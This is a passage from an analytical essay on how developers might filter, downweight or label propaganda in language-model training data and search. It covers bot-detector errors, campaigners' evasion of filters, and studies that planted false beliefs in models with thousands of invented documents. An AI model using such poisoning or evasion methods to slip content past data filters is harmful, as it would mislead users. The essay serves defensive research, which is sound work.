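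Their theoretical objection also applies to training data. Choosing a cut-off requires an assumption about how common bots are, so if researchers then use that cut-off to count bots, their reasoning is circular. A developer would make the same mistake by choosing a cut-off for manipulative text and then using it to measure how much of the web is manipulative.

Cresci and colleagues, who include makers of Botometer, reply that public figures are a poor test because staff often run their accounts. They also say that Gallwitz and Kreil counted accounts that automatically post news headlines as human, while many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot, and that testing one detector can't discredit a whole field. The point about definitions is fair, because a tool built to find automation isn't wrong when it finds it. But it doesn't explain the errors about German politicians. Rauchfleisch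 and Kaiser checked all 27 who scored above the cut-off and found only one with any sign of automation, a politician whose Facebook posts were automatically copied to Twitter. Most of the others had not tweeted much.

Botometer's makers have objected to some uses of it. When Elon Musk cited it in his 2022 dispute with Twitter over fake accounts, Kai-Cheng Yang, one of its makers, said Twitter was counting something different, according to Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour*.

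### Hamilton 68

From August 2017 to December 2018, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American project that tracks foreign interference, ran a public dashboard called Hamilton 68. It showed which hashtags and links were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance considered linked, "wittingly or unwittingly", to Russian influence activities. The Alliance kept the list of accounts secret. Journalists often reported that Russian bots were promoting whatever the dashboard showed that day.

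Twitter used the dashboard's requests for data to work out which accounts were on the list. The journalist Matt Taibbi later published parts of the company's internal review in Racket News. Only 36 of the 644 accounts were registered in Russia. The Daily Dot, which had run three stories based on the dashboard, also reported that figure. Twitter's staff thought most of the accounts belonged to real people, largely in the United States, Canada and Britain. Yoel Roth, a senior safety official at Twitter, wrote that the dashboard "falsely accuses a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being Russian bots". The list included a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution.

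The Alliance replies that it never called all the accounts Russian or automated, and repeatedly told journalists that some were real users. It had looked for networks that engaged with Russian state media and influence operations, then used software to pick the most influential accounts in them. It didn't review every account, because it wanted to measure the network as a whole. It also rejects the claim that there was no foreign activity behind #ReleaseTheMemo, a hashtag supporting a Republican memo about the Russia investigation. Data Twitter later released showed more than 5,000 mentions by accounts linked to foreign operations, though the Alliance had said at the time that these were probably a very small part of the total.

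The emails Taibbi quotes are better evidence of a bad list and careless reporting than of fraud, although he calls the dashboard a scam. The figure of 36 out of 644 doesn't give an error rate, because an American can spread Russian propaganda without living in Russia. "Linked, wittingly or unwittingly" is so vague that it's hard to say what would count as an error. The Alliance's defence would not help a developer in any case, because a list can describe a network fairly well on average and still be wrong about many of the people in it. A developer who downweights the network's pages penalises those people too.

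### When a rule affects one side more

Flags, right or wrong, tend to fall more on some groups than others. If mistakes fell on pages at random, they would hardly matter. The Olmo developers discarded about 96% of the documents they started with, and losing a random 2% of the rest would probably make no noticeable difference to the model.

That alone doesn't show that a rule is biased. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Trump, and the other half had shared one supporting Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

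The researchers then looked at which news sites the users had linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people also rated the sites, because critics might suspect the fact-checkers of favouring Democrats. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. A politically neutral rule against sharing such links would therefore have penalised the Trump group more.

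The researchers say only that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias in either direction. The study doesn't show that Twitter was unbiased, or that it suspended these users for the links they shared. The researchers also warn that these users don't represent Americans in general. A balanced panel removes most of the partisan slant from the ratings, but not mistakes that both sides make, such as distrusting unfamiliar sites.

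Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found a similar pattern without using fact-checkers. They studied Community Notes on X, which appear only if users who normally disagree rate them as helpful. Of 19,569 posts with these notes, 13,658 were by Republicans and 5,911 by Democrats, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Republicans were not posting more overall, according to a random sample of posts, but the sample doesn't measure how many people read each side's posts. Widely read posts are more likely to attract notes, so some of the gap may come from differences in audience.

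A developer who finds that a test flags one side more needs to know whether that side breaks the rule more often or the test is less accurate on its pages. Suppose each side has 10,000 pages, and the test catches 90% of deceptive pages on both sides and wrongly flags 2% of side A's honest pages. Side B could end up with about 900 flags either because more of its pages are deceptive or because the test wrongly flags more of its honest pages.

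| | Side A | Side B, if it deceives more | Side B, if the test is less accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive pages | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Deceptive pages flagged | 180 | 720 | 180 |
| Honest pages wrongly flagged | 196 (2%) | 184 (2%) | 725 (7.4%) |
| All flags | 376 | 904 | 905 |
| Flags that are right | 48% | 80% | 20% |

The totals for side B are almost the same in both cases, but an honest page on side B is as likely as one on side A to be flagged by mistake in one case, and nearly four times as likely in the other. To tell which case applies, the developer has to check a sample of each side's pages by hand, preferably with reviewers from both sides.

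Any imperfect test with the same error rates for both sides gives each side grounds for complaint if one side deceives more than the other. If side B deceives more, side A can point out that most flags against its members are wrong, while most of those against side B are right. Side B can point out that it is flagged more than twice as often as side A.

Both situations happen in practice. A fair rule against disguised local news sites would remove more conservative than liberal text from the Tow Center's collection. By contrast, Botometer was less accurate about German politicians than American ones, and many quality filters remove African American Language more often than other English. A filter using Hounsel and colleagues' technical clues could also wrongly remove small newspapers, because disinformation sites more often used cheap registrars and mass-market hosting, and a local paper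 with little money may use them too.

### What campaigners do once they know the rule

A campaigner who knows the rule will first change whatever is easiest to change. Suppose half of the campaign pages in the first example come from operators who adapt, and the test catches only 20% of those pages. It then catches 27,500 campaign pages in total instead of 45,000. It still wrongly flags 199,000 legitimate pages, because most honest publishers have never heard of the rule and change nothing. Precision falls from 18% to 12%.

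Some of the changes people make to pass a test would be welcome. A sponsor that names itself in the first sentence of every article passes the concealment test because it is no longer hiding its role. A campaigner who drops checkable falsehoods to get past fact-checkers has improved the text somewhat, although it can still mislead through its choice of facts. Rewording a hundred copies of a text so that they look independent has no such benefit, because readers are just as deceived as before.

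The evidence that is hardest to fake usually takes time or other people's cooperation to produce. Hounsel and colleagues found that real news sites tended to have older domains, registered further into the future and often through companies that serve businesses. They argue that copying this would take planning, money and business relationships, which might deter a small fraudster but not a government. Reporters who answer the phone, years of published corrections, and citations from outlets that the campaigner doesn't control are harder to fake.

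But an honest newcomer, such as a newspaper founded last month, doesn't have these things either. Giving doubtful text less weight instead of removing it makes each mistake smaller but no less frequent.

Nobody has run all five tests on the same web pages, so the comparison below is a judgement based on partial evidence.

| Test | Likely false positives | Likely misses | Ease of evasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
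| Concealment | Exiles, dissidents and people with pen names; few others if the developer requires proof of a false identity | Campaigns nobody has exposed; governments that script real newspapers | Moderate: a convincing false identity takes work, and honest disclosure removes the problem |
| Payment | Charities, public broadcasters and think tanks, if any funding counts | Sponsors whose payments never become public | Easy: a sponsor can pay through an intermediary |
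| Coordination | Newspapers that print agency stories, petitions, parishes, politicians reacting to the same event | Single sites, small groups and reworded text | Increasingly easy for wording; harder for ownership and site history |
| Claim checking | Pages that contradict a mistaken authority or quote a falsehood to debunk it | Selective truths, unsettled questions and value judgements | Easy for skilled writers, though they must give up checkable falsehoods |
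| Domain ratings | New and small publishers, if unrated sites get a low weight | New campaign sites, if unrated sites get a normal weight; articles placed on respected sites | Easy if a new domain starts with a clean record; hard if trust takes years to earn |

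## Should doubtful text be removed, given less weight or labelled?

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the developer does next. The developer can remove the flagged page, give it less weight, limit the total amount that any one owner or repeated text can contribute, or keep the page and label it with its source.

### Removal and reduced weight

Removal is the simplest option, since it takes only a list of sites or a classifier with a cut-off. The developer can instead give flagged pages less weight, either by keeping each one with a fixed probability or by keeping them all and reducing how much each one changes the model in training.

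In the earlier example of 10 million pages, the test flagged 45,000 campaign pages and 199,000 legitimate ones, and missed 5,000 campaign pages. Giving flagged pages a weight of 0.2 instead of removing them would retain more of the legitimate text, but also more of the campaign's.

| | No action | Weight of 0.2 | Removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate text lost (in pages) | 0 | 159,200 | 199,000 |
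| Campaign text remaining (in pages) | 50,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| Campaign share of all text | 0.50% | 0.14% | 0.05% |

Removing flagged text loses about 4.4 legitimate pages for every campaign page, and giving it less weight reduces both in the same ratio. If harm and benefit were proportional to the amount of text, giving flagged text less weight would therefore never be the best choice. It would be best to remove everything flagged if a campaign page did more than 4.4 times as much harm as a legitimate page did good, and otherwise to leave it all in at full weight.

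A compromise makes sense because models probably don't learn in proportion to the amount of text. The first fifth of a newspaper's archive is likely to teach a model more than the last fifth, which repeats much of the same information. A campaign may also need a minimum amount of text to have any effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave a finished model extra training on invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

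NewsGuard estimates that the Pravda network published about 18,000 articles per false claim. A weight of 0.2 would leave the equivalent of 3,600 articles, which is within that range, and a weight of 0.05 would leave 900, which is below it. The threshold in pretraining could be very different, because Slocum and colleagues trained the model on a concentrated mix of equal parts false text and ordinary web text.

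Giving flagged text less weight can also remove a small publisher entirely if the developer does it by keeping only a random share of pages. If each flagged page has a one-in-five chance of being kept, a blog with three such pages has about an even chance of losing all of them. The developer can avoid this by keeping every page and reducing how much the model is adjusted in response to each flagged one.

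### Caps on owners and repeated text

A campaigner can make up for a weight of 0.1 by publishing ten times as much, but can't get past a cap on each owner's total weight on a topic this way. If an owner has n pages on a topic and n is larger than the cap c, each page gets a weight of c/n. In the earlier data void, one campaign had 900 of 1,000 pages, and a weight of 0.1 still left it with 47% of the topic's total weight. A cap of 50 pages per owner would leave it with a third, if no other owner exceeded the cap.

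With a cap on how much text each site can supply, the developer doesn't have to decide whether anyone is manipulative. But a low cap on every site would remove a lot of useful text, because much of it comes from a few large sites. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that 0.2% of the sites in one popular training set supplied about 42% of it. A cap within each disputed topic would remove less, though somebody would have to choose the topics and decide whether to exempt sites like Wikipedia.

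A cap on text from each owner only works if the developer knows which sites that owner controls. The Pravda network's 150 or more domains would each get their own allowance until someone connected them. An owner cap would also do little about Chinese state text, because most of it appears on other people's sites. A cap on repeated text would help more with that. Allowing one page per state article would cut such text from 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX to at most about 0.4%. The cap should apply only to the copied passage, because removing the whole page would also remove comments from people who quoted the article to disagree with it.

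### Training with the source attached

Labelling a text leaves it at full weight and gives the model a chance to learn where the text came from. Gao and colleagues put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. The model had to predict only the text. They left the names out of the last 10% so the finished model would work without them. A small model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on benchmark tests as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

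The names also gave the researchers some control over the model's answers. The model scored 60.9% on a common-sense test when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Random codes worked as well as real names in training, so the main benefit seems to come from showing the model which pages belong together. A developer could therefore give every owner a code without judging any of them.

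Other researchers have had mixed results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, got a similar saving from full web addresses, but only when the test prompts included worked examples. They could not reproduce the results of Gao and colleagues' method. A score that sorted pages into a few quality levels didn't help, though Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that a finer score did. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that labels can make a model worse at working out the kind of text from a short prompt.

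These experiments measured general ability, not whether a model learns to distrust an unreliable source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested trust more directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They trained a model on statements about which famous person a made-up name stood for, each tagged with one of two random codes. Statements with one code always agreed with the rest of the training data, and statements with the other never did. They then trained it on new statements with the same codes but no other data to check them against. The model relied more on the statements with the trustworthy code. The effect was small, but stronger in larger models. In *Taken out of context* (2023), models similarly learned to give the answers of whichever named news source the other training examples supported.

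In both experiments, the model learned which sources were reliable by comparing them with other text. That could help in a data void. If a model learned from well-documented subjects that the Pravda network is often wrong, it might also rely less on the network's claims about subjects that nobody else covers. For this to work, the developer would have to give all the network's domains the same code.

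Written warnings have done much worse. Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers on their false documents reduced models' belief only in the most blatant falsehoods. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes models that learned from thousands of documents about the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The models came to believe he had won, even though strongly worded notices at the start and end of each document said that none of it was true. Models do understand such notices when they read them in a prompt.

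In Penman's own tests, a small model trained on documents with such notices recognised the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Penman then removed the notices and used a separate program to edit the changes that training made to the model, which raised the figure to about 91%. Another version taught the model to attribute the claims to a named organisation, which is close to what a source label is meant to do. Penman tested this on only one model, and as extra training after pretraining. The failure of written warnings makes a single line at the top of a page look like weak protection, but it doesn't prove that naming the sponsor would fail too, because a sponsor's name isn't a denial.

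Labels might also let a model tell users where it learned something. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) gave identifiers to 100,000 artificial documents about invented people and taught a small model to cite them. When the model answered a question correctly, its first choice of identifier was right 47% of the time. This required repeating the identifier after every sentence, which made the training text about 80% longer. Placing it once at the start or end worked badly, unless the model recited the rest of the document before citing it. A model would therefore be unlikely to tell users about a sponsor named only in a footer, even if text extraction kept the name.

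### Two tests of filters in search

The Global Disinformation Index tested removal in October 2026, but in search rather than in training. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

A model can repeat a claim without endorsing it. When Claude's answers repeated a claim, they presented it as true 28% of the time and flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and 20%. Out of all 128 answers, Claude presented a claim as true in about 20% and Mistral in about 34%. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating it as fact. Claude attributed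 the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found only Russian state media reporting it.

These rates are much higher than the rate of under 10% that Greene and Shapiro found, mainly because GDI chose to test data voids. They measure how chatbots do on the hardest subjects, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user sees propaganda.

GDI then had Claude exclude 191 sites from its searches, and compared 34 answers with and without the list. The excluded sites appeared in 30 of the 34 answers without the list and in only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one set and 13 in the other. With so few answers, GDI could have missed a fairly large effect, so the list may have helped a little or even made things worse. GDI had hoped such a list might solve the problem, and still recommends it as a partial solution.

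This is probably because the claims were available elsewhere. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) reports that some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network by May 2025 but still repeated Russian disinformation, citing other propaganda sites. The network mostly copies other people's material, so blocking it leaves the originals available. Greene and Shapiro also found that avoiding a source and avoiding its views are different skills, since Gemini did best at not citing Kremlin domains while ChatGPT did best at not agreeing with the Kremlin.

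NewsGuard's test of its own filters had a much better result, with no false claims repeated. But the test combined two filters. One restricted the sources to publishers NewsGuard considered reliable, and the other gave the model NewsGuard's own debunk whenever a question or answer matched a false claim in its database. NewsGuard doesn't report how well either filter worked alone, and GDI's result suggests that the debunks were the main reason for this result. NewsGuard also sells both datasets to AI companies, which gives it a reason to choose a test that its datasets would pass.

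In training, as in search, blocking a site doesn't block its claims if other sites make them too. A developer who removes the Pravda network will still train on the state media articles it copied. But in search, the next result replaces a blocked page, whereas removing a page from training data doesn't bring in another. If only the removed sites made a claim, the model would never learn it from its training data and might answer that it didn't know. For claims that haven't spread, removal could therefore work better in training than in GDI's test, though a mistaken removal would last until the next model.

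NewsGuard's success with debunks suggests that developers could add good text as well as remove bad text. In a data void with 900 campaign pages and 100 others, adding 100 reliable pages changes the balance as much as halving the campaign's weight. A developer that added text instead of removing it would also be less likely to silence anyone by mistake, though it would have to decide which pages were reliable.

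### Disclosure labels that readers never see

Most of the Clock Tower X sites have only a few hundred visitors a month, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, an excerpt from Drop Site's article. Any influence they have will probably come mostly through chatbots. A user who reads a chatbot's answer but doesn't open the link won't see the statement that the site works for Israel. Some answers may not include a link, because GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without citing sources. The AI search assistants that answered questions about Latvia's election rarely mentioned that a source was state-affiliated.

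Passing the label to the model may not be enough. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site gave a different figure. The models changed their answers by about the same amount whether the site was reliable or not. The site's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, though both effects were small. Asking a model to rate the source first helped somewhat.

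Even stating a source's reliability explicitly in the prompt has uneven effects. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's open model Gemma followed a wrong hint 1.3% of the time when told that the hint's source was right 20% of the time, and 58.6% of the time when told that the source was right 90% of the time. The difference hardly affected GPT-5.4. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that two models moved towards a hint even when told that its source was never right.

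A more dependable approach is for the search software to copy the sponsor's name from the page and display it beside the link, regardless of how the model interprets it. Users could then judge the source. This wouldn't help with claims that the model learned in training, which usually come without a link.

### Can a model know too little about propaganda?

A model that has never read propaganda may be worse at recognising it. The closest evidence comes from experiments with toxic language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining made a model less likely to produce such text, but also worse at identifying it. Li, Chen and colleagues found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that small models trained on more toxic text were more toxic at first, but that their toxicity was easier to remove afterwards, with less damage to their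 other abilities. Toxicity filters can also remove mentions of minority groups, according to research cited in the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023).

Propaganda may not work the same way. An insult is usually recognisable from its wording, but a report from a fake institute can read exactly like one from a real institute. A Russian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation better than a Ukrainian-oriented one. Exposure could explain this, but the two models also differed in other ways. On the other hand, Anthropic's weapons filter removed some dangerous knowledge without a significant loss of harmless abilities.

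A model can also learn about propaganda from what others write about it. Claude needs to have read about Sputnik to tell a user that it belongs to the Russian state, but it doesn't need thousands of Sputnik's own articles. The risk that a model will know too little about propaganda is therefore a good reason to keep some examples, and a better reason to keep the journalism and fact-checks that quote and explain campaigns. It isn't a good reason to train on millions of Pravda articles at full weight.

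### Matching the response to the evidence

Removal makes most sense when flags are nearly always right. If 91% of flags are right, as in the example where two independent tests had to agree, removing ten campaign pages also removes one legitimate page. If only 18% are right, it also removes 44 legitimate pages. The table shows one reasonable way to apply this to the cases so far.

| What the developer knows | Response | Example |
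| --- | --- | --- |
| The publisher lied about who was behind the text in a way that matters | Remove the site | The Burke Institute |
| Several signs point to one hidden operator, but nobody has identified it | Count the sites as one and give that one a low weight | The 37 local news sites |
| The publisher names its sponsor but presents itself as independent | Reduce the weight modestly and attach the sponsor's name | The Hanover Institute |
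| The sponsor and its purpose are clear | Keep full weight, under the same cap as everyone else, and attach the sponsor's name | Paxpoint |
| Only a name or address is missing | Do nothing | An exile's blog |

Someone who thinks Hanover's small print is sufficient would move Hanover down a row. Openly sponsored text should still keep more weight than hidden campaigns receive on average, or sponsors will have a reason to hide. Its label may have little effect in training, but it is easy to attach and does the publisher no harm if the model learns nothing from it.

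Developers should also keep a copy of any text they remove and record why they removed it. If a site turns out to be honest, they can restore its text for the next model.

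## Who has the standing to decide, and by what procedure?

The person who decides whether the Hanover Institute's small print is good enough will normally work for the developer. Neither the institute nor the people who later ask the model about Gaza will have chosen that person. Writers on AI and political philosophy offer four main views of who should make such decisions and on what grounds.

The developer may be free to choose, as an editor is. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI companies select training data and build filters much as editors choose what to print, and that courts should protect both. His best argument is that a government with power over what models say could make them avoid whatever embarrasses it, and he asks readers to imagine their political enemies holding that power.

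The view that a developer should apply only rules that all sides could reasonably accept comes mainly from the American political philosopher John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he held that a state uses its power legitimately only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, think the same ideals apply to AI developers, who can at least get closer to neutrality.

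Others think the developer should follow the best available knowledge even when one side objects. One reason, which Fisher and colleagues give themselves, is that a perfectly balanced model might have to include misinformation if one political side's information is less accurate. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a fuller defence of this view in 1991.

Finally, the decision may belong to the public. *Pile of Law* (2022), which presents a large collection of legal text for training, points out that courts and governments have long had to decide which private or offensive details to withhold from published documents. Their rules may not be the best possible, but developers could borrow them because judges and legislators worked them out in the open. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes projects in which public deliberation shapes a model's "constitution", the written principles that guide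 its behaviour. In 2023, for example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on such principles, but did not ask them which web pages a model should learn from.

These views are partly about different questions. A developer may have a legal right to choose the text and still owe people a better reason than its own preference.

### What American law protects

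The Congressional Research Service notes that the First Amendment restrains Congress and state governments, not companies. A private developer who discarded every page by Republicans or by Democrats would not violate it. First Amendment law is still a useful analogy, because American judges have spent decades working out what makes a rule about speech fair.

A limit on loudspeaker noise is content-neutral, since the police can enforce it without listening to the words. A ban on political signs is content-based, because someone has to read the sign to enforce it, but it treats all parties alike. A ban on signs that criticise the mayor is viewpoint-based, and judges almost always strike such rules down. A developer's test for false identities resembles the noise limit. A test for false claims is content-based, and it becomes viewpoint-based when the two sides disagree about whether the claim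 is true.

The closest precedent for a developer's own rights is the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how social media companies could remove, demote or label posts. The Texas law barred large platforms from doing any of this because of a post's viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back without a final ruling, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained why Texas would probably lose over services such as Facebook's main feed. She wrote that selecting and ordering other people's speech is a form of expression, even if the compiler rejects only a handful of messages, and that a state may not override those choices to improve the balance of viewpoints.

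The government has to be viewpoint-neutral, but it generally can't force a company's feed to be. If *Moody* covers training data at all, a law requiring developers to weight all political viewpoints equally would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge for the same reason.

It is uncertain whether the Supreme Court's NetChoice decision protects a developer's choice of training text. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) reads the decision as protecting mainly the choices that enforce a platform's own content guidelines. On this reading, a developer who published a standard against manipulation and applied it would have a better claim than one whose classifier picked pages to raise benchmark scores. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice at all if it leaves the decisions to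 an AI tool.

Lower courts may also divide these choices differently. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises an August 2026 ruling from San Jose that, by its account, protects decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it. That distinction would be hard to apply to a training set, where only relative weights matter, because cutting one site's weight to a tenth gives the same shares as multiplying every other site's weight by ten.

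### When an equal rule has unequal effects

A developer who is legally free to choose may still want a rule that both sides can accept. A viewpoint-neutral rule is the obvious candidate, but it can hurt one side more than the other. In the Tow Center's collection, for example, a rule against disguised local news sites would hurt conservatives more.

Rawls distinguished three kinds of neutrality. A rule is neutral in procedure if people can justify it without relying on contested moral values. It is neutral in aim if nobody designed it to favour one outlook, and neutral in effect if it leaves every outlook as successful as before. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) quotes him as calling neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible", because any lasting set of institutions affects which ways of life attract followers. Klosko, in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, notes that Rawls claimed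 only neutrality of aim for his own theory.

Neutrality of aim is too easy to satisfy, though. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten imagines legislators who make the majority's religion official because they think it will strengthen the state's authority. They have no opinion on whether the religion is true, so their aim is neutral, yet they plainly favour one religion. Patten proposes "neutrality of treatment" instead, which means giving rival outlooks the same help or hindrance, whatever the result. A town that opens its field to any team sport treats softball players and cricketers equally, even if the softball players get many games and the few cricketers never find enough people for one.

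Patten contrasts this with a special tax on lacrosse. The tax formally applies to everyone, since anyone who takes up lacrosse has to pay it, but it singles out one group's activity. A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose one party mostly builds fake local newspapers and the other mostly pays influencers who don't disclose the money. A rule against fake newspapers would apply to both parties but penalise only one party's way of hiding. A fairer rule would target what is wrong with both methods, which is that readers don't know who is behind the message. The test would also have to be equally accurate on both parties' honest pages.

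American judges have reached a similar position. Massachusetts once barred most people from standing within 35 feet of the entrance to an abortion clinic, which mostly kept away opponents of abortion. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a majority of the Supreme Court held that the law was content-neutral because whether people broke it depended on where they stood, not what they said. But all nine justices agreed to strike it down. The majority found that the state had restricted far more speech than it needed to, when it could have prosecuted people who actually blocked the entrances. A developer's rule can therefore be acceptable even if it affects one side more than the other, but the unequal effect is a good reason to look for a narrower rule. For example, it might be enough to count 37 linked sites as one instead of removing them.

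Patten thinks that governments have a duty of fairness that doesn't apply in the same way to individuals. A developer with hundreds of millions of users is somewhere between the two. People who dislike one newspaper can buy another, and Fisher and colleagues count a variety of models with different leanings as a kind of neutrality. But variety helps less if most developers start from the same web crawl and buy ratings from the same company.

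A deeper problem with Rawls's approach is deciding whose agreement matters. He allowed public arguments to rely on the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". Tobacco companies spent decades paying for controversy about smoking and cancer, so if an objection were enough to exclude a claim, any campaigner could get one excluded by funding objections to it. Rawls avoids this by counting only the objections of reasonable people, but then somebody has to decide who is reasonable. Klosko adds that Rawls never shows that citizens share the basic ideas from which he derives his rules. A developer who claims that everyone could accept a rule should probably ask people whether they accept it.

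In his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) argues that setting a moral question aside can itself mean taking a side. In 1858 Stephen Douglas wanted national politicians to stay neutral on slavery and let each territory decide. Abraham Lincoln replied that this made sense only if slavery was not a grave wrong. The same objection would apply to a developer who, because both sides have supporters, gave equal weight to people who document an atrocity and people who deny it.

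### Goldman's case for withholding evidence

In *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991), Goldman argues that someone who controls the evidence on a question may sometimes withhold part of it from the people deciding, without consulting them, if this makes them more likely to believe the truth. His main example, which Pritchard's *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Value* (2013) also discusses, is the US Federal Rules of Evidence. A judge may keep relevant evidence of a defendant's past crimes from jurors. If a past conviction should double the odds of guilt but jurors would multiply them by 20, they will judge more accurately without hearing about it.

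This is a good argument for downweighting some campaigns. If a model treats the Pravda network's 18,000 articles on a claim somewhat like 18,000 witnesses, downweighting them may bring its answers closer to what the evidence supports. Downweighting also interferes less than it would in a courtroom, since anyone can still visit the sites.

However, the rules of evidence have protections that a training set lacks. Congress enacted them publicly, lawyers for both sides can argue about what to exclude, and a convicted defendant can appeal. Goldman's example supports withholding evidence within an institution like that, which is quite different from letting an engineer do it alone.

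Joshi (2025) argues in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that hiding evidence to improve people's views on one question can distort their views on others, because what they should believe depends on all their evidence. Suppose a website makes 100 claims that a model can compare with other text, 40 of them false, and a fact-checking filter removes 36 of the false ones. Of the claims that remain, 94% are true, up from 60%, so the site looks more reliable than it is. A model that learns which sources to trust from their records, as small experiments suggest models can, will then trust the site more on subjects that nobody else covers. Giving the whole site less weight, instead of removing individual claims, avoids this problem.

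It also matters what the filter is supposed to improve. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* explains that defenders of this kind of control don't have to agree on what counts as an improvement. A filter might increase the share of true statements in a model's answers but make the model worse at explaining why many Russians support the war. Some philosophers reject arguments for such control in particular settings. Veber (2021), in *The Epistemology of No Platforming*, denies that concern for knowledge ever gives universities a good reason to keep out speakers with objectionable views. But that conclusion doesn't transfer easily to pretraining, because a model can't question a web page the way students can question a speaker.

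Joshi concludes that anyone who withholds evidence for other people's benefit must be in an unusually strong position to know what is true. A developer meets that standard on the question of whether Zelensky banned Truth Social. In February 2021, Facebook did not meet it on the origin of COVID-19, even though it had consulted the WHO.

### No notice and nowhere to appeal

When a social network removes a page, the owner can see that it is gone, complain, and tell a journalist. A publisher whose training weight falls from 1 to 0.1 can't see the change, because its site stays online and has as many visitors as before. Asking the model questions won't reveal it either, because the model's answers also depend on many other pages and on later training. Even if the developer admits a mistake, the correction has no effect until the next model.

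Chatbot users also have no list of what the model didn't learn from and may never suspect that anything is missing, whereas someone who suspects that a library has left out a book can check the catalogue.

A publisher loses less when a developer leaves its text out of training data than when a social network removes it. It keeps its site and its readers, and it never had an agreement with the developer. Many newspapers don't want crawlers to take their text. Users may have a better complaint, because they rely on the answers without knowing how the developer chose the sources.

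Developers could not notify every publisher whose text they leave out of training data. The Florida and Texas laws in *Moody* required platforms to give a reason to each user whose post they removed or altered. One appeals court thought explaining millions of decisions a day was too burdensome, another thought the companies could expand their existing complaints process, and the Supreme Court left the question open. The numbers are far larger for training data. The Olmo developers discarded more than 240 billion documents before they began to score quality.

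But most of those documents were duplicates, spam or in the wrong language. A developer could explain only its decisions about manipulation, and do so for whole sites, which would reduce the number to perhaps a few thousand. It could let anyone look up a domain and see its weight, a short reason and an address for complaints. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), California requires general summaries of training data, which don't have to go into that much detail.

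Campaigners could also use a lookup page to learn that the developer had caught them. The developer could limit the damage by giving the reason, such as "three of the named authors say they never wrote for this site", without explaining how it found out. Some campaigners would still register a new domain. Even so, the page seems worthwhile for sites that face removal, because without it an honest publisher would have no chance to correct a serious mistake.

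### Procedures that people already use

The editors of English Wikipedia use a public noticeboard to discuss whether sources are reliable. Anyone can join in, and an editor who took no part usually sums up the arguments. A public list records the outcomes, with links to the discussions. In 2017 the editors judged the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, generally unreliable. In 2024 they reached the same conclusion about the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, but only on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

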